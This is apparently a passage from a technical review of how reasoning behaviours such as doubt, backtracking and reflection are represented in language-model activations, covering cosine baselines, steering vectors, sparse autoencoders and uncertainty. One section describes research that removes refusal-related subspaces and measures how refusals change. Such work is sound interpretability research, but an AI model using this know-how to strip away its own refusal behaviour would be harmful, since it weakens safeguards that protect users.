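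For example, let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the three coordinate axes. Let the first subspace be the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂, and the second the plane spanned by e₁ and (0, 1/2, √3/2). Then AᵀB has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1/2), and its singular values are 1 and 1/2. The principal angles are therefore 0° and 60°, so the planes share one dimension and are 60° apart in the other. Two planes through the origin always share at least a line in three dimensions, but they need not in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, so an angle of 0° there would be a meaningful result.

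Researchers often reduce the angles to a single number. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses the mean angle, which is 30° for the two planes above. Their mean cosine is 0.75, and their mean squared cosine is 0.625. Each of these averages loses information. Two planes that are 30° apart in both dimensions also have a mean angle of 30°, but they have no dimension in common. This difference would matter a great deal for doubt and backtracking, so it is better to report every angle.

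In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether an overlap reflected a shared mechanism. They located the subspaces in which Llama-3.1-8B represents its answers to sums and to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The overlap between tasks rose around layers 16 to 20, far above the level for random subspaces. When they copied the contents of the combined subspaces at layer 18 from a sum such as "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model often answered "February", which is month 14 counting past December. It evidently uses the same addition mechanism for both tasks. Such transfers are much better evidence about mechanisms than the angle between two directions.

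### How large a cosine should be expected by chance

The simplest baseline is the cosine between two random directions, which is usually close to 0. The squares of a random unit vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. The vector's cosine with any fixed direction behaves like one of its entries, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For a residual stream with 5,120 entries, this is 0.014, and Luo and colleagues measured the same value in Qwen3-14B. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore about seven standard deviations from zero.

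But the standard is too easy to beat, because a model's activations aren't spread evenly through the space. In GPT-2, an extreme case, *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.997 among 2,000 randomly chosen vectors. Subtracting one average from another removes what all activations have in common, but the remaining variation is concentrated in relatively few directions, so any two vectors computed from it will tend to lie in those directions. When Luo and colleagues drew random directions from the eight dimensions in which activations varied most, the cosine with their steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.34, close to the 1/√8 expected if the model had only eight dimensions.

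A shuffled-label baseline accounts for this. The researcher keeps the real activations, shuffles the labels, extracts a direction in the usual way and repeats this many times. Luo and colleagues did so for a vector against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. The vector was an average of differences between paired examples, so for each pair they randomly chose which example counted as positive. The cosines between the 320 shuffled vectors and the real one had a standard deviation of 0.58, and a quarter exceeded 0.5.

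This standard deviation is roughly the typical size of a pair's difference along the real direction, divided by the typical length of a pair's difference. For their data, the ratio was 0.61. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce the standard deviation, because the shuffled average gets shorter but computing a cosine divides by its length, which cancels the change. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

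For doubt and backtracking, one could shuffle the labels among the passages in each trace, extract two sham vectors and compute their cosine, perhaps a thousand times. If the real cosine fell well inside the resulting range, the uneven activations would be enough to explain it. The behaviours might still be related, because a range this wide can hide a real relationship. Luo and colleagues ran into a similar problem with steering. Four of their shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, but all four had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were nearly copies and shuffling had not removed the original direction as intended.

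Venhoff and colleagues compare their cosines with neither baseline. A "moderate" similarity might be remarkable or entirely ordinary for these activations.

Another approach is whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) gives the whitened cosine as

uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u × vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

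where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 in the first entry and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their whitened cosine is 0, because nearly all of their similarity comes from the entry in which everything varies. The difficulty is in estimating Σ. The paper used 600 activations per layer, too few to determine the variance in every direction, and added a small constant so that the matrix could be inverted. Its whitened cosines also depended heavily on the layer, ranging from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at layer 30.

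Whitening doesn't give a uniquely correct cosine either, because a cosine depends partly on the choice of coordinates. One can stretch an axis of a network's internal space and adjust the later weights to compensate. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) did this with an image classifier, and the cosines changed even though the classifier computed exactly the same function.

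Projections onto two perpendicular directions can still be correlated. If most activations lie near the line through the origin and (1, 1), for example, their projections onto (1, 0) and (0, 1) rise and fall together. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap* therefore also measures how similar the projections are across examples. Doubt and backtracking could likewise have perpendicular directions, yet the projections onto both could be high in the same sentences.

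### Two ways to get a misleading cosine

The extraction method can change the cosine between two directions even with unlimited data and evenly distributed activations. The next two calculations illustrate this with idealised numbers and are not estimates for a real model.

The first concerns the comparison set. Suppose there are K equally common behaviours whose average activations are perpendicular and have length 1. Subtracting the overall average m from each gives the difference-in-means vectors. The dot product of any average with m is 1/K, and so is the dot product of m with itself. For two different behaviours, therefore:

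- The dot product of their vectors is 0 − 1/K − 1/K + 1/K = −1/K.
- The squared length of each vector is 1 − 2/K + 1/K = 1 − 1/K.
- The cosine is −(1/K) / (1 − 1/K) = −1/(K − 1).

With six behaviours, the cosine is −0.2. The behaviours look slightly opposed, although their averages are perpendicular.

Real behaviours aren't equally common, and this can reverse the sign of the cosine. If deduction makes up 75 per cent of the data and five other behaviours 5 per cent each, the same calculation gives a cosine of +0.32 between any two of the rare ones, because both vectors point away from deduction. This could have contributed to the positive similarity between doubt and backtracking, but by itself it would make all the rare behaviours similar to one another, not just this pair.

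Using only deduction as the comparison set would make the problem worse, giving a cosine of 0.5. Cheng and colleagues, who found the nearly perpendicular directions for confidence and commitment discussed earlier, don't use a shared comparison set. Their confidence direction contrasts high with low confidence, and their commitment direction contrasts final answer proposals with earlier ones.

The second calculation concerns labelling errors. Suppose the true averages for doubt and backtracking, d and b, are perpendicular and have length 1, after subtraction of any common average. If the judge gives a share ε of the passages in each group the other group's label, the measured averages are

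D = (1 − ε)d + εb and B = (1 − ε)b + εd

Their dot product is 2ε(1 − ε), and each has a squared length of (1 − ε)² + ε². The cosine is therefore

2ε(1 − ε) / ((1 − ε)² + ε²)

The cosine is 0.22 if 10 per cent of the labels are wrong and 0.47 if 20 per cent are. Only confusion between these two behaviours has such a large effect. If 10 per cent of each group were really deduction, with an average perpendicular to both, the cosine would be just 0.01. The judge's overall error rate is therefore less useful than the rate at which it confuses doubt with backtracking, ε, which a person could estimate by relabelling a sample. Once ε is known, the correction is easy, because (1 − ε)D − εB points exactly along d.

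The choice of tokens can mix the groups even when every label is right. When a statement of doubt comes directly before a change of approach, the token before the backtracking passage is the last token of the doubt. If this happened every time, and one in ten tokens in the backtracking group came from the doubt, the cosine between two otherwise perpendicular directions would be about 0.11.

So doubt and backtracking would have a moderate positive cosine if they shared part of their representation, but also if their representations were perpendicular and GPT-4o confused the two in a tenth or a fifth of cases. Noise instead makes related behaviours look less alike, because random errors in two estimates seldom point the same way.

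### Removing what the behaviours have in common

Two behaviours may also look alike because both accompany some third thing. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tried to remove such a common factor before comparing subspaces. They mainly studied refusals of five kinds of request, such as requests for harmful or copyrighted material. All five involve a decision to refuse, which could make their representations look alike whatever else distinguished them. The method has five steps:

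1. Give the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. Subtract one final-token activation from the other.
2. Pool these differences across the five categories, subtract their average, and find the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the differences vary most.
3. Score how strongly the model leans towards refusing each request, using the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". Select the two components that correlate best with this score.
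4. Remove those two components from every difference.
5. For each category, take the two main components of what is left as its subspace. The overlap of two categories is the mean squared cosine of their principal angles, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical).

Step 2 subtracts the average difference, which is the difference-in-means vector. These subspaces therefore describe how the differences vary from request to request. Comparing average shifts would require skipping that subtraction.

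The last column below shows the overlap when the researchers resampled the data for a category and estimated its subspace again.

| Model | Different categories, before removal | Different categories, after removal | Same category, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.402 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.331 |

Sharma and colleagues say that the shared decision accounts for most of the overlap before removal. In these averages, that is true only for Llama, because the overlap in the other two models rose slightly after removal.

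They also call the subspaces stable, because the re-estimated ones overlap hundreds of times more than random subspaces, which score about 0.0005. But testing whether two categories differ requires comparing their overlap with the overlap between two estimates of the same category. In Llama and Mistral, these overlaps were about the same, so either the categories have nearly the same subspace or the estimates are too noisy to distinguish them. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because the last column comes from a single layer and the others are averages over twelve.) Anyone comparing doubt with backtracking could run the same check by splitting the doubtful passages in half and extracting a direction from each half. If those two directions had a cosine of only 0.6, a cosine of 0.5 between doubt and backtracking would be nearly as high as it could get.

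Sharma and colleagues then removed each category's subspace from the activations and measured the effect on refusals. In Llama, this changed the refusal score by 4.06 on average for the category itself and by 3.71 for the others. The effects were also lopsided. In Gemma, removing the subspace for deceptive requests had a large effect on refusals of harmful and sexual requests, but removing the subspaces for those two categories had little effect on refusals of deceptive requests. Overlap predicted the side effects only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.46, and some pairs with little overlap affected each other strongly. One likely reason is that the interventions used the subspaces from before step 4, which still contained part of the common decision. Removing that part would affect every category.

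To separate the two, they also split pairs of overlapping subspaces into shared and private directions, similar to the split proposed for the doubt vector. Removing the shared directions changed refusals in both categories, while the effect of removing the private ones was often more concentrated in one category.

For reasoning traces, the obvious common factor is whether the model is about to continue or stop, since doubt and backtracking both tend to come before more reasoning. Removing the components that predict this could also remove a real connection between the two behaviours. Suppose the direction for doubt is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for backtracking is (1, 0, 1), where the first entry represents a tendency to continue. Their cosine is 0.5 before the first entry is removed and 0 afterwards. If doubt leads to backtracking by making the model continue, the cosine of 0 leaves out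 that link. It is safer to report both cosines, along with what the removed component predicts.

### When a single average describes a behaviour badly

All of these comparisons assume that the average is typical of the individual examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined when this is true. He used 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. For example, one question tests for short-sightedness by asking whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. He gave Llama 2 7B Chat each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and subtracted one activation from the other. He then averaged 250 of these differences to get a steering vector.

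The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the test questions steering made the intended answer less likely. Depending on the behaviour, the figure ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. Two properties of the training data predicted how well a vector would work:

- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. When it was low, the examples pointed in many different directions and the mean resembled few of them.
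- **Separability** is the distance between the positive and negative examples along the mean direction, relative to their spread. When it was low, the two groups overlapped.

The groups were linearly separable, but the difference between their averages was a poor guide to the direction that separated them. Even where the groups overlapped along that difference, a linear classifier that took their spread into account could separate them almost completely. Too little data wasn't the main problem, since for most behaviours a vector from 100 pairs already had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500.

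Doubt in reasoning traces could easily be such a case. If doubt about the arithmetic and doubt about the method had perpendicular directions of equal length, their average would have a cosine of only 0.71 with each. With ten such kinds of doubt, the cosine would be 0.32. The average might then be closer to the backtracking vector than to many instances of doubt. Venhoff and colleagues had no matched pairs, but one could subtract the overall average from each doubtful passage's activation and measure the result's cosine with the doubt vector, without running the model again.

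Braun also extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt, for instance with or without an explicit instruction and with or without the answer filled in. The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although vectors from all seven kinds of prompt steered the model about equally well. The vectors differed partly because the activations came from different tokens. Vectors extracted in different ways may therefore be nearly perpendicular even if they concern the same behaviour. This also applies to Cheng and colleagues' directions, because they extracted the confidence direction after an added question and the commitment direction at the answer proposal.

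Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that successful steering can't, in principle, identify a unique direction. If some component of the activation has no effect on the later layers, a researcher can add any amount of it to a steering vector without changing the output. This argument is sound for small steering strengths, wherever such components exist. Their experiments are less convincing. They compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from a principal component analysis and found similar effects on the text despite cosines from −0.54 to 0.32. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a cosine of −0.54 could equally have been 0.54. And if two vectors that point in largely opposite directions have nearly the same effect, the most likely explanation is that neither has much effect.

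## Finding behaviours without labels: sparse autoencoders and clustering

Difference-in-means requires a list of behaviours chosen in advance. If the model's reasoning is divided up differently from the list, the method averages over the wrong groups, and the results don't reveal the error. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers first learn directions from unlabelled activations and then check which behaviours the directions match. Finding separate directions for doubt and backtracking this way would be better evidence that the two are distinct than extracting two vectors with labels that already separate them.

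### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation h into a list of feature values z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to 0. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant vector. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels no one knows yet.

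Training adjusts the two matrices to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps the features sparse, meaning that only a few have non-zero values for any one activation. Suppose an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can reconstruct this exactly as 3 units of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 units of the third. The sparsity penalty is lower for the second option, which uses only one feature. If activations like (3, 4) are typical of doubtful sentences, the SAE will tend to learn (0.6, 0.8) as a feature, even without labels showing which sentences are doubtful.

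Many SAEs penalise the sum of the feature values because the number of active features has no useful gradient. This penalty makes the values too small. For example, if the right value is 5, minimising (5 − z)² + λz gives z = 5 − λ/2. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* that a Top-K SAE avoids this problem by keeping the K largest values and setting the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

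Researchers usually train SAEs on single tokens and give them tens of thousands of features. But a check or a change of approach takes up a whole sentence, so the two main studies of reasoning behaviours use one activation per sentence or step, and far fewer features. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also gives the autoencoder the earlier steps as context, so its features describe what each step adds. That should help with backtracking, since a plan is only a change of approach if an earlier plan was different.

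### Features for reflection and backtracking

Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Texas at Austin developed RISE, which applies an SAE to an R1-derived model with 1.5 billion parameters. They collected the model's responses to 500 competition-style maths problems from the MATH dataset and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on one activation per step. They kept the number of features small because they expected reasoning behaviours to be much less complex than language as a whole.

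They also prove that an SAE trained on enough data will recover the true behaviour directions, apart from their order and length. The proof assumes that each activation is a sum of a few behaviour directions plus a little noise, and that no two of these directions are too similar. Specifically, if k directions can be active at once and the largest cosine between any two is μ, then (2k − 1)μ must be below 1, even without noise. With k = 2, the largest cosine must be below 1/3, so the guarantee would not cover doubt and backtracking if their cosine were 0.4. Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions on the directions the SAE had learned, because no one can observe the true ones. This check is weak because an SAE that had merged two behaviours into one feature could pass it.

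Once the sparse autoencoder was trained, GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and the researchers looked up which features had the highest values on each kind of step. The features' names therefore depend on the labels, although their directions were learned from unlabelled data. Because RISE's reflection label covers both doubt and checking, the features can show whether backtracking differs from the two combined, but not whether it differs from doubt alone.

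### What a map of the features can show

Zhang and colleagues used a method called UMAP to plot the 2,048 feature directions as points on a two-dimensional map. The features for reflection and backtracking were concentrated in small areas, while those for other steps were spread over the whole map.

UMAP finds the nearest neighbours of each point in the original space, here by cosine similarity, and then arranges the points on a plane so that neighbours stay close together. If the reflection features form a tight group on the map, many of them probably point in similar directions. But a plane can't preserve all the distances among points in a 1,536-dimensional space, and UMAP mostly doesn't preserve the long ones. Two groups at right angles to each other could look the same on the map as two groups only 40° apart. A group's position on the map, such as the bottom right, has no meaning, and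 its size and the empty space around it mean little and can change with the settings.

The silhouette score is a better measure because it uses the original distances. For each feature it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other features in its group and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for well-separated groups, around 0 for overlapping ones and negative for features that lie nearer to another group than to their own. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, for example, it is 0.25.

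Reflection and backtracking were both clearly separated from other steps, but only modestly from each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two occupy overlapping subspaces. The separation scores were generally higher in later layers, with a dip just before the final layer. The researchers rescaled the scores across layers for plotting, so the curves show which layers have the greatest separation but not how large it is.

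The length or difficulty of the problems may also explain why these behaviours separate from other steps. When the researchers compared responses of under 1,000 tokens with responses of over 8,000, the features most active in each also formed separate groups. Long responses usually contain more reflection and backtracking, so a feature that responds to long or difficult problems could end up in the reflection group. Comparing reflection with other steps from the same response would avoid this.

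### Steering with the features

To change how much a model reflects, Zhang and colleagues averaged the directions of the reflection features into one vector, w. They left out features that were strongly active for more than one behaviour. At the last token of each step, they then changed the activation to

h′ = h + αw(w · h)

Setting α to 1 doubles the activation's projection onto w, and setting it to −1 removes it. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of α, but its results fit a plus sign.) On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the average number of reflection steps per problem changed as follows:

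| α | Reflection steps |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | 58.6 |
| −1 | 73.6 |
| 0 | 90.5 |
| 1 | 131.0 |
| 1.5 | 166.9 |

The effect is large and grows steadily with α. Disruption alone probably doesn't explain it, because a merely disruptive vector would be unlikely to reduce reflection when applied with the opposite sign. Disruption can increase reflective text, though. When Cheng, Lu and colleagues suppressed one highly active feature in a 7-billion-parameter R1-derived model, the model wrote more self-monitoring phrases and repeated itself. Steering with the features also worked on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it raised reflection from 53.2 steps to 62.8 or lowered it to 45.4, and raised backtracking from 11.8 to 20.3 or lowered it to 6.5.

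Part of the rise on AIME25 may be due to response length. The figures are counts rather than shares, and steering towards reflection makes responses longer, which leaves room for more steps of every kind. When asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the model reflected four times without steering, six times with the vector added and twice with it removed. It gave the same correct answer in all three cases.

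Leaving out the features common to several behaviours is a sensible way to build a precise tool, but if reflection and backtracking share some features, the vectors built from the rest will look more distinct than the behaviours are. The paper also doesn't report separately how much the reflection vector changes backtracking or the reverse. That comparison is crucial for judging whether the two behaviours are distinct, and it is missing for the difference-in-means vectors too.

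Zhang and colleagues applied the vector after the model's last layer, which limits what it can do. No attention or MLP step follows, and the activation is only converted into probabilities for the next token. The vector can therefore act only by changing the choice of the next word, which here is the first word of the next step. If it makes "Wait" more likely and the model generates that word, the model then takes that word as input and continues with reflection. The vector does have a causal effect on reasoning through the generated text, but it need not represent anything more about reflection than that a word like "Wait" comes next.

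### A direction for confidence

In RISE's other experiment, Zhang and colleagues searched for features without using the labels at any stage. They gave each of the 2,048 features a score, multiplied each feature's direction by its score, and added the sum to the activations. They then adjusted the scores to minimise the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The highest-scoring features define what they call the confidence vector.

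Steering with this vector cut reflection on AIME25 from 90.5 steps per problem to 33.8, and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3 to 20.0 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30. On GPQA-Diamond, steering with one sign of the vector reduced both behaviours, and steering with the opposite sign increased them. The researchers also combined the three best confidence vectors, tuning the proportions separately for each problem. This raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points and reduced the number of tokens by 13.69 per cent.

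So a single vector that no one designed to affect reflection or backtracking suppresses both, and suppresses backtracking more. Both may depend on a common state of low confidence, but the method also allows a simpler explanation. At the start of a step, "Wait" and an ordinary continuation such as "So" may both have substantial probability. Making "Wait" less likely then lowers the entropy, whether or not the model has become more confident in its answer. Since the researchers applied the vector at the last layer, it can directly change only the probabilities of particular words. At the start of steps, it replaced "Wait" and "Alternatively" with numbers and other words typical of calculation.

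The name "confidence vector" therefore goes beyond the evidence. Justifying it would require showing that steering also raises the confidence the model reports in its answers, or how often it reaches the same answer again, and RISE measures neither.

### A taxonomy from clustering

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, make the SAE so small that it works as a clustering method. They allow it between 5 and 50 features, of which at most three can be active in a sentence. With so few, each feature has to stand for a common kind of sentence. They build the taxonomy in four stages:

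1. They collect a reasoning model's traces on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and average the activations within each sentence.
2. They train a Top-K SAE on these averages. Sentences that activate the same feature form a cluster.
3. A language model reads 100 of the sentences that activate the feature most and 100 random ones from the cluster. It then writes a title and a description.
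4. Language models score the resulting list of categories.

The score is the average of consistency, completeness and independence. For consistency, a judge reads a category's description and decides which of a set of sentences belong to it, and F1 is averaged over the categories. For completeness, the judge rates from 0 to 10 how well each sentence fits its assigned category. Sentences would get low ratings if the list had no suitable category for them. Independence is the share of category pairs whose similarity in function the judge rates below 0.5. Ten categories make 45 pairs, so if 36 of them are below the limit, independence is 0.8.

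The researchers tried six layers and ten dictionary sizes in each of nine reasoning models. Scores improved little beyond 10 to 20 categories, and the researchers selected taxonomies with 5 to 15. When people labelled the clusters of one model, their descriptions matched 14 of the 15 category titles, so the titles, which a language model generated, have some human support.

Independence here concerns the meanings of the descriptions. Venhoff and colleagues also tried measuring it by the cosines between feature directions, but these were close to 1 in every configuration, so they couldn't be used to tell good taxonomies from bad ones. Presumably the averaged activations share a large component, which each feature has to include because there are so few features. Geometric similarity can be misleading, since categories with clearly different meanings had almost the same direction, and the SAE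 could still sort the sentences by the small differences that remained.

It also makes the paper's stability test harder to interpret. The researchers trained one SAE five times from different random starting points and matched the features between every two runs. In 93.3 per cent of the matched pairs, the cosine similarity was above 0.7, whereas earlier work had found only about 30 per cent for large SAEs. But if the features within a run are nearly parallel, almost any pairing would exceed 0.7. The figure would be convincing if unmatched features had much lower cosines, or if the runs assigned the same sentences to the same clusters.

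The taxonomy for a 32-billion-parameter model derived from R1 has 15 categories, including "Expressing Uncertainty" (e.g. "I'm not sure") and "Verifying Intermediate Results" (e.g. "Hmm, that seems correct"). This suggests that doubt and checking can be told apart in the model's activations, although the description of the uncertainty category also lists "I should double-check". The taxonomy for a 14-billion-parameter model has only five categories, and one of them, "Metacognitive Markers", groups "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let me think" together.

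Neither model has a category for backtracking. "Alternatively" appears among the typical phrases for "Enumerating additional factors" in the larger model and for "Conditional Reasoning" in the smaller one. Perhaps changes of approach are too rare in answers to multiple-choice questions to get their own feature when there are so few. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which learned to reason without copying another model's traces, has 15 categories, but none for doubt, checking or backtracking. So whether these behaviours emerge as categories depends on the model and on how many categories the researcher allows.

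### Putting the categories into a base model

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model, called the base model. The main purpose of the taxonomy is to find out whether reasoning training teaches the base model new behaviours or teaches it when to use the ones it already has. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by building a hybrid of the base and reasoning models.

The researchers ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. The SAE showed which category was active in the reasoning model at each of these tokens. For each category, they then trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activation, made it more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. A small network set how strongly the vector was applied. In the hybrid, the base model writes the text. Whenever the reasoning model would have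 chosen a different token, the SAE picks a category and the corresponding vector is added to the base model's activation.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

If the base model solves 40 per cent of the problems, the reasoning model 80 per cent and the hybrid 70 per cent, the hybrid has recovered 75 per cent of the gap.

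On three sets of maths problems, average recovery was about 76 per cent for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers. The researchers steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. Average recovery was 11 per cent for four models that had learned by imitating R1's traces. The two smallest recovered practically nothing, and the two larger ones about 15 to 20 per cent. QwQ-32B, which learned in both ways, recovered about 20 per cent.

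Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while imitation gives it new ones. The result for reinforcement learning is impressive, given that the hybrid has at most 15 vectors. The conclusion about imitation is less certain, because one vector per category may be too crude to reproduce R1's way of writing even if the base model has similar behaviours. Either way, results from one kind of model may not carry over to the other, and RISE and the earlier steering study both used models that had imitated R1.

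The hybrid's performance doesn't show that the categories are functionally distinct, because a vector could help for reasons unrelated to its category. An earlier version of the paper, which used a different steering procedure, reported a recovery of 91 per cent for QwQ-32B on one set of problems. In that version, accuracy was 63.4 per cent for the base model, 77.8 per cent when the hybrid picked categories at random, and 84.4 per cent when it used the right ones. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't depend on choosing the right category. Much of it seems to have come from a general vector that made the base model give fuller explanations.

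### Do the features detect reasoning or just words?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity itself can produce features for words that accompany reasoning instead of features for the reasoning. They model the activation of a reasoning passage as

h = av + bg

where v is the direction of a cue that is always the same, such as "wait", and g is the content, which varies from passage to passage. The content is spread evenly over n directions, all perpendicular to one another and to v, and has an average squared length of 1.

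Suppose a and b are both 1, n is 100 and λ is 0.2. The content then contributes only about 0.1 in each direction. As in the earlier calculation, the penalty lowers every value by λ/2, here 0.1, and anything smaller than that becomes zero. The cue keeps a value of 0.9, but only 15 per cent of the content's squared length survives. If the content is spread over 900 directions, it contributes about 0.033 in each, and 0.04 per cent survives. In general, Ma and colleagues prove that the squared length that survives is on average no more than

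b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

For Top-K SAEs, the share that survives is at most (K/n)(2 ln(2n) + 2). With K = 3, as in the clustering study, and n = 1,000 directions, this limit is about 5 per cent.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the content has no direction of its own. If all changes of approach shared some component, however the model phrased them, that component would be as constant as a cue, and the SAE would keep it for the same reason. The theorem shows that SAEs favour whatever stays the same across examples. A recurring word is an obvious candidate, but experiments are needed to find out whether there are others.

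For their experiments, Ma and colleagues say that a genuine reasoning feature must meet three criteria:

- It is active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases.
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they chose the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. For each feature, they then took a few of the words or phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted them into web text. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the change in the feature's average activity divided by the standard deviation. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded, depending on the combination.

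That range includes effects as small as d = 0.2, and each feature's score is its best result from several ways of inserting the words. Across the three main models, the share of features with a large effect (d of at least 0.8) ranged from 23 to 66 per cent. Only one of the three, an R1-derived Llama, was a reasoning model. On maths traces, 77 per cent of its features responded to the insertions and 46 per cent showed a large effect. On general questions, the shares were 59 and 25 per cent.

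The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects, wrote ordinary text designed to activate it, and rewrote reasoning passages to make it inactive without changing their meaning. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if the feature's activity reached half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a rewritten passage counted if the activity stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. It judged none of the 248 to be genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

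### What this means for RISE

Ma and colleagues name RISE among the studies to which their warning applies, but they didn't test its features. They looked for features that separate reasoning from web text, and the best of these will include many for the vocabulary of maths problems and worked solutions. RISE instead compares steps within the same kind of trace, where that vocabulary is much the same throughout. A feature that separates a check from a change of approach might not be among the top 100 for separating reasoning from web text.

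The criteria are also very strict. Given ten rounds to search for exceptions, a capable language model could probably find some for almost any feature, including useful ones. Ma and colleagues didn't run the procedure on features known to be genuine, so no one knows how many would pass. They also say that their results concern single features and don't rule out that many features together represent reasoning. RISE's steering vectors are averages of several features, and a group may respond more consistently to a behaviour than any single feature in it.

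RISE's steering results still hold, because a vector that works by making "Wait" more likely still changes how often a model re-examines its work. The effect is proportional to the vector's strength and extends to unfamiliar kinds of problem. The finding that reflection and backtracking activate different features from ordinary steps also holds as evidence that these behaviours can be decoded from activations, though response length may account for part of the difference.

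The evidence doesn't support the claim that Zhang and colleagues found disentangled features for reflection and backtracking themselves. A simple keyword list gave mostly the same labels as their judges, so a feature that detected only "Wait" could pass for a reflection feature, and one that detected only "Alternatively" for a backtracking feature.

If the features do detect words, the modest separation between reflection and backtracking is rather surprising. "Wait" and "Alternatively" are easy to tell apart, so features for these words should exaggerate the difference between the behaviours. The two groups of features may overlap because both words are likely at the same points in a trace, where the model might either carry on or stop and reconsider.

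Swapping the usual words between the steps would help to show whether the backtracking features represent more than a word. A check could begin "Alternatively, I can test this with a small number", and a change of approach could begin "Wait, I'll use a different method". If the features still activated on the change of approach, they would represent more than its usual wording.

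## How uncertainty is represented

RISE's confidence vector lowers the entropy of the next token, whereas Cheng and colleagues derived their confidence direction from the number a model reports when asked how sure it is. Experiments from 2026 suggest that these two measures depend on at least two internal quantities, so the choice of method matters. Anyone who claims that a model represents uncertainty and self-correction separately therefore has to say which kind of uncertainty they mean.

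### First-order and second-order uncertainty

Researchers who study human decisions distinguish two possible sources of confidence. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same process that makes the choice, so it is high when the evidence strongly favours one option. In a second-order account, another process evaluates the choice and can draw on other information, which would explain how people can notice a slip the moment they make it.

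A language model's first-order uncertainty is the spread of its probabilities over possible next tokens, and its second-order uncertainty is what it can report about its answer. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 and picks the first, so its first-order confidence is 0.55. If someone then shows it the question and its answer and asks how likely the answer is to be right, it may well output 90 per cent. This report comes from a separate run of the model, and the two numbers need not match.

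Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on either kind. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each, in four phases:

1. The model answers every question. The researchers record the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on other questions. They then ask the model to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
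2. The model gets the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
3. The researchers steer the model towards high or low confidence while it chooses.
4. They tell the model to abstain if its confidence is below a threshold, which they vary from 0 to 100 per cent.

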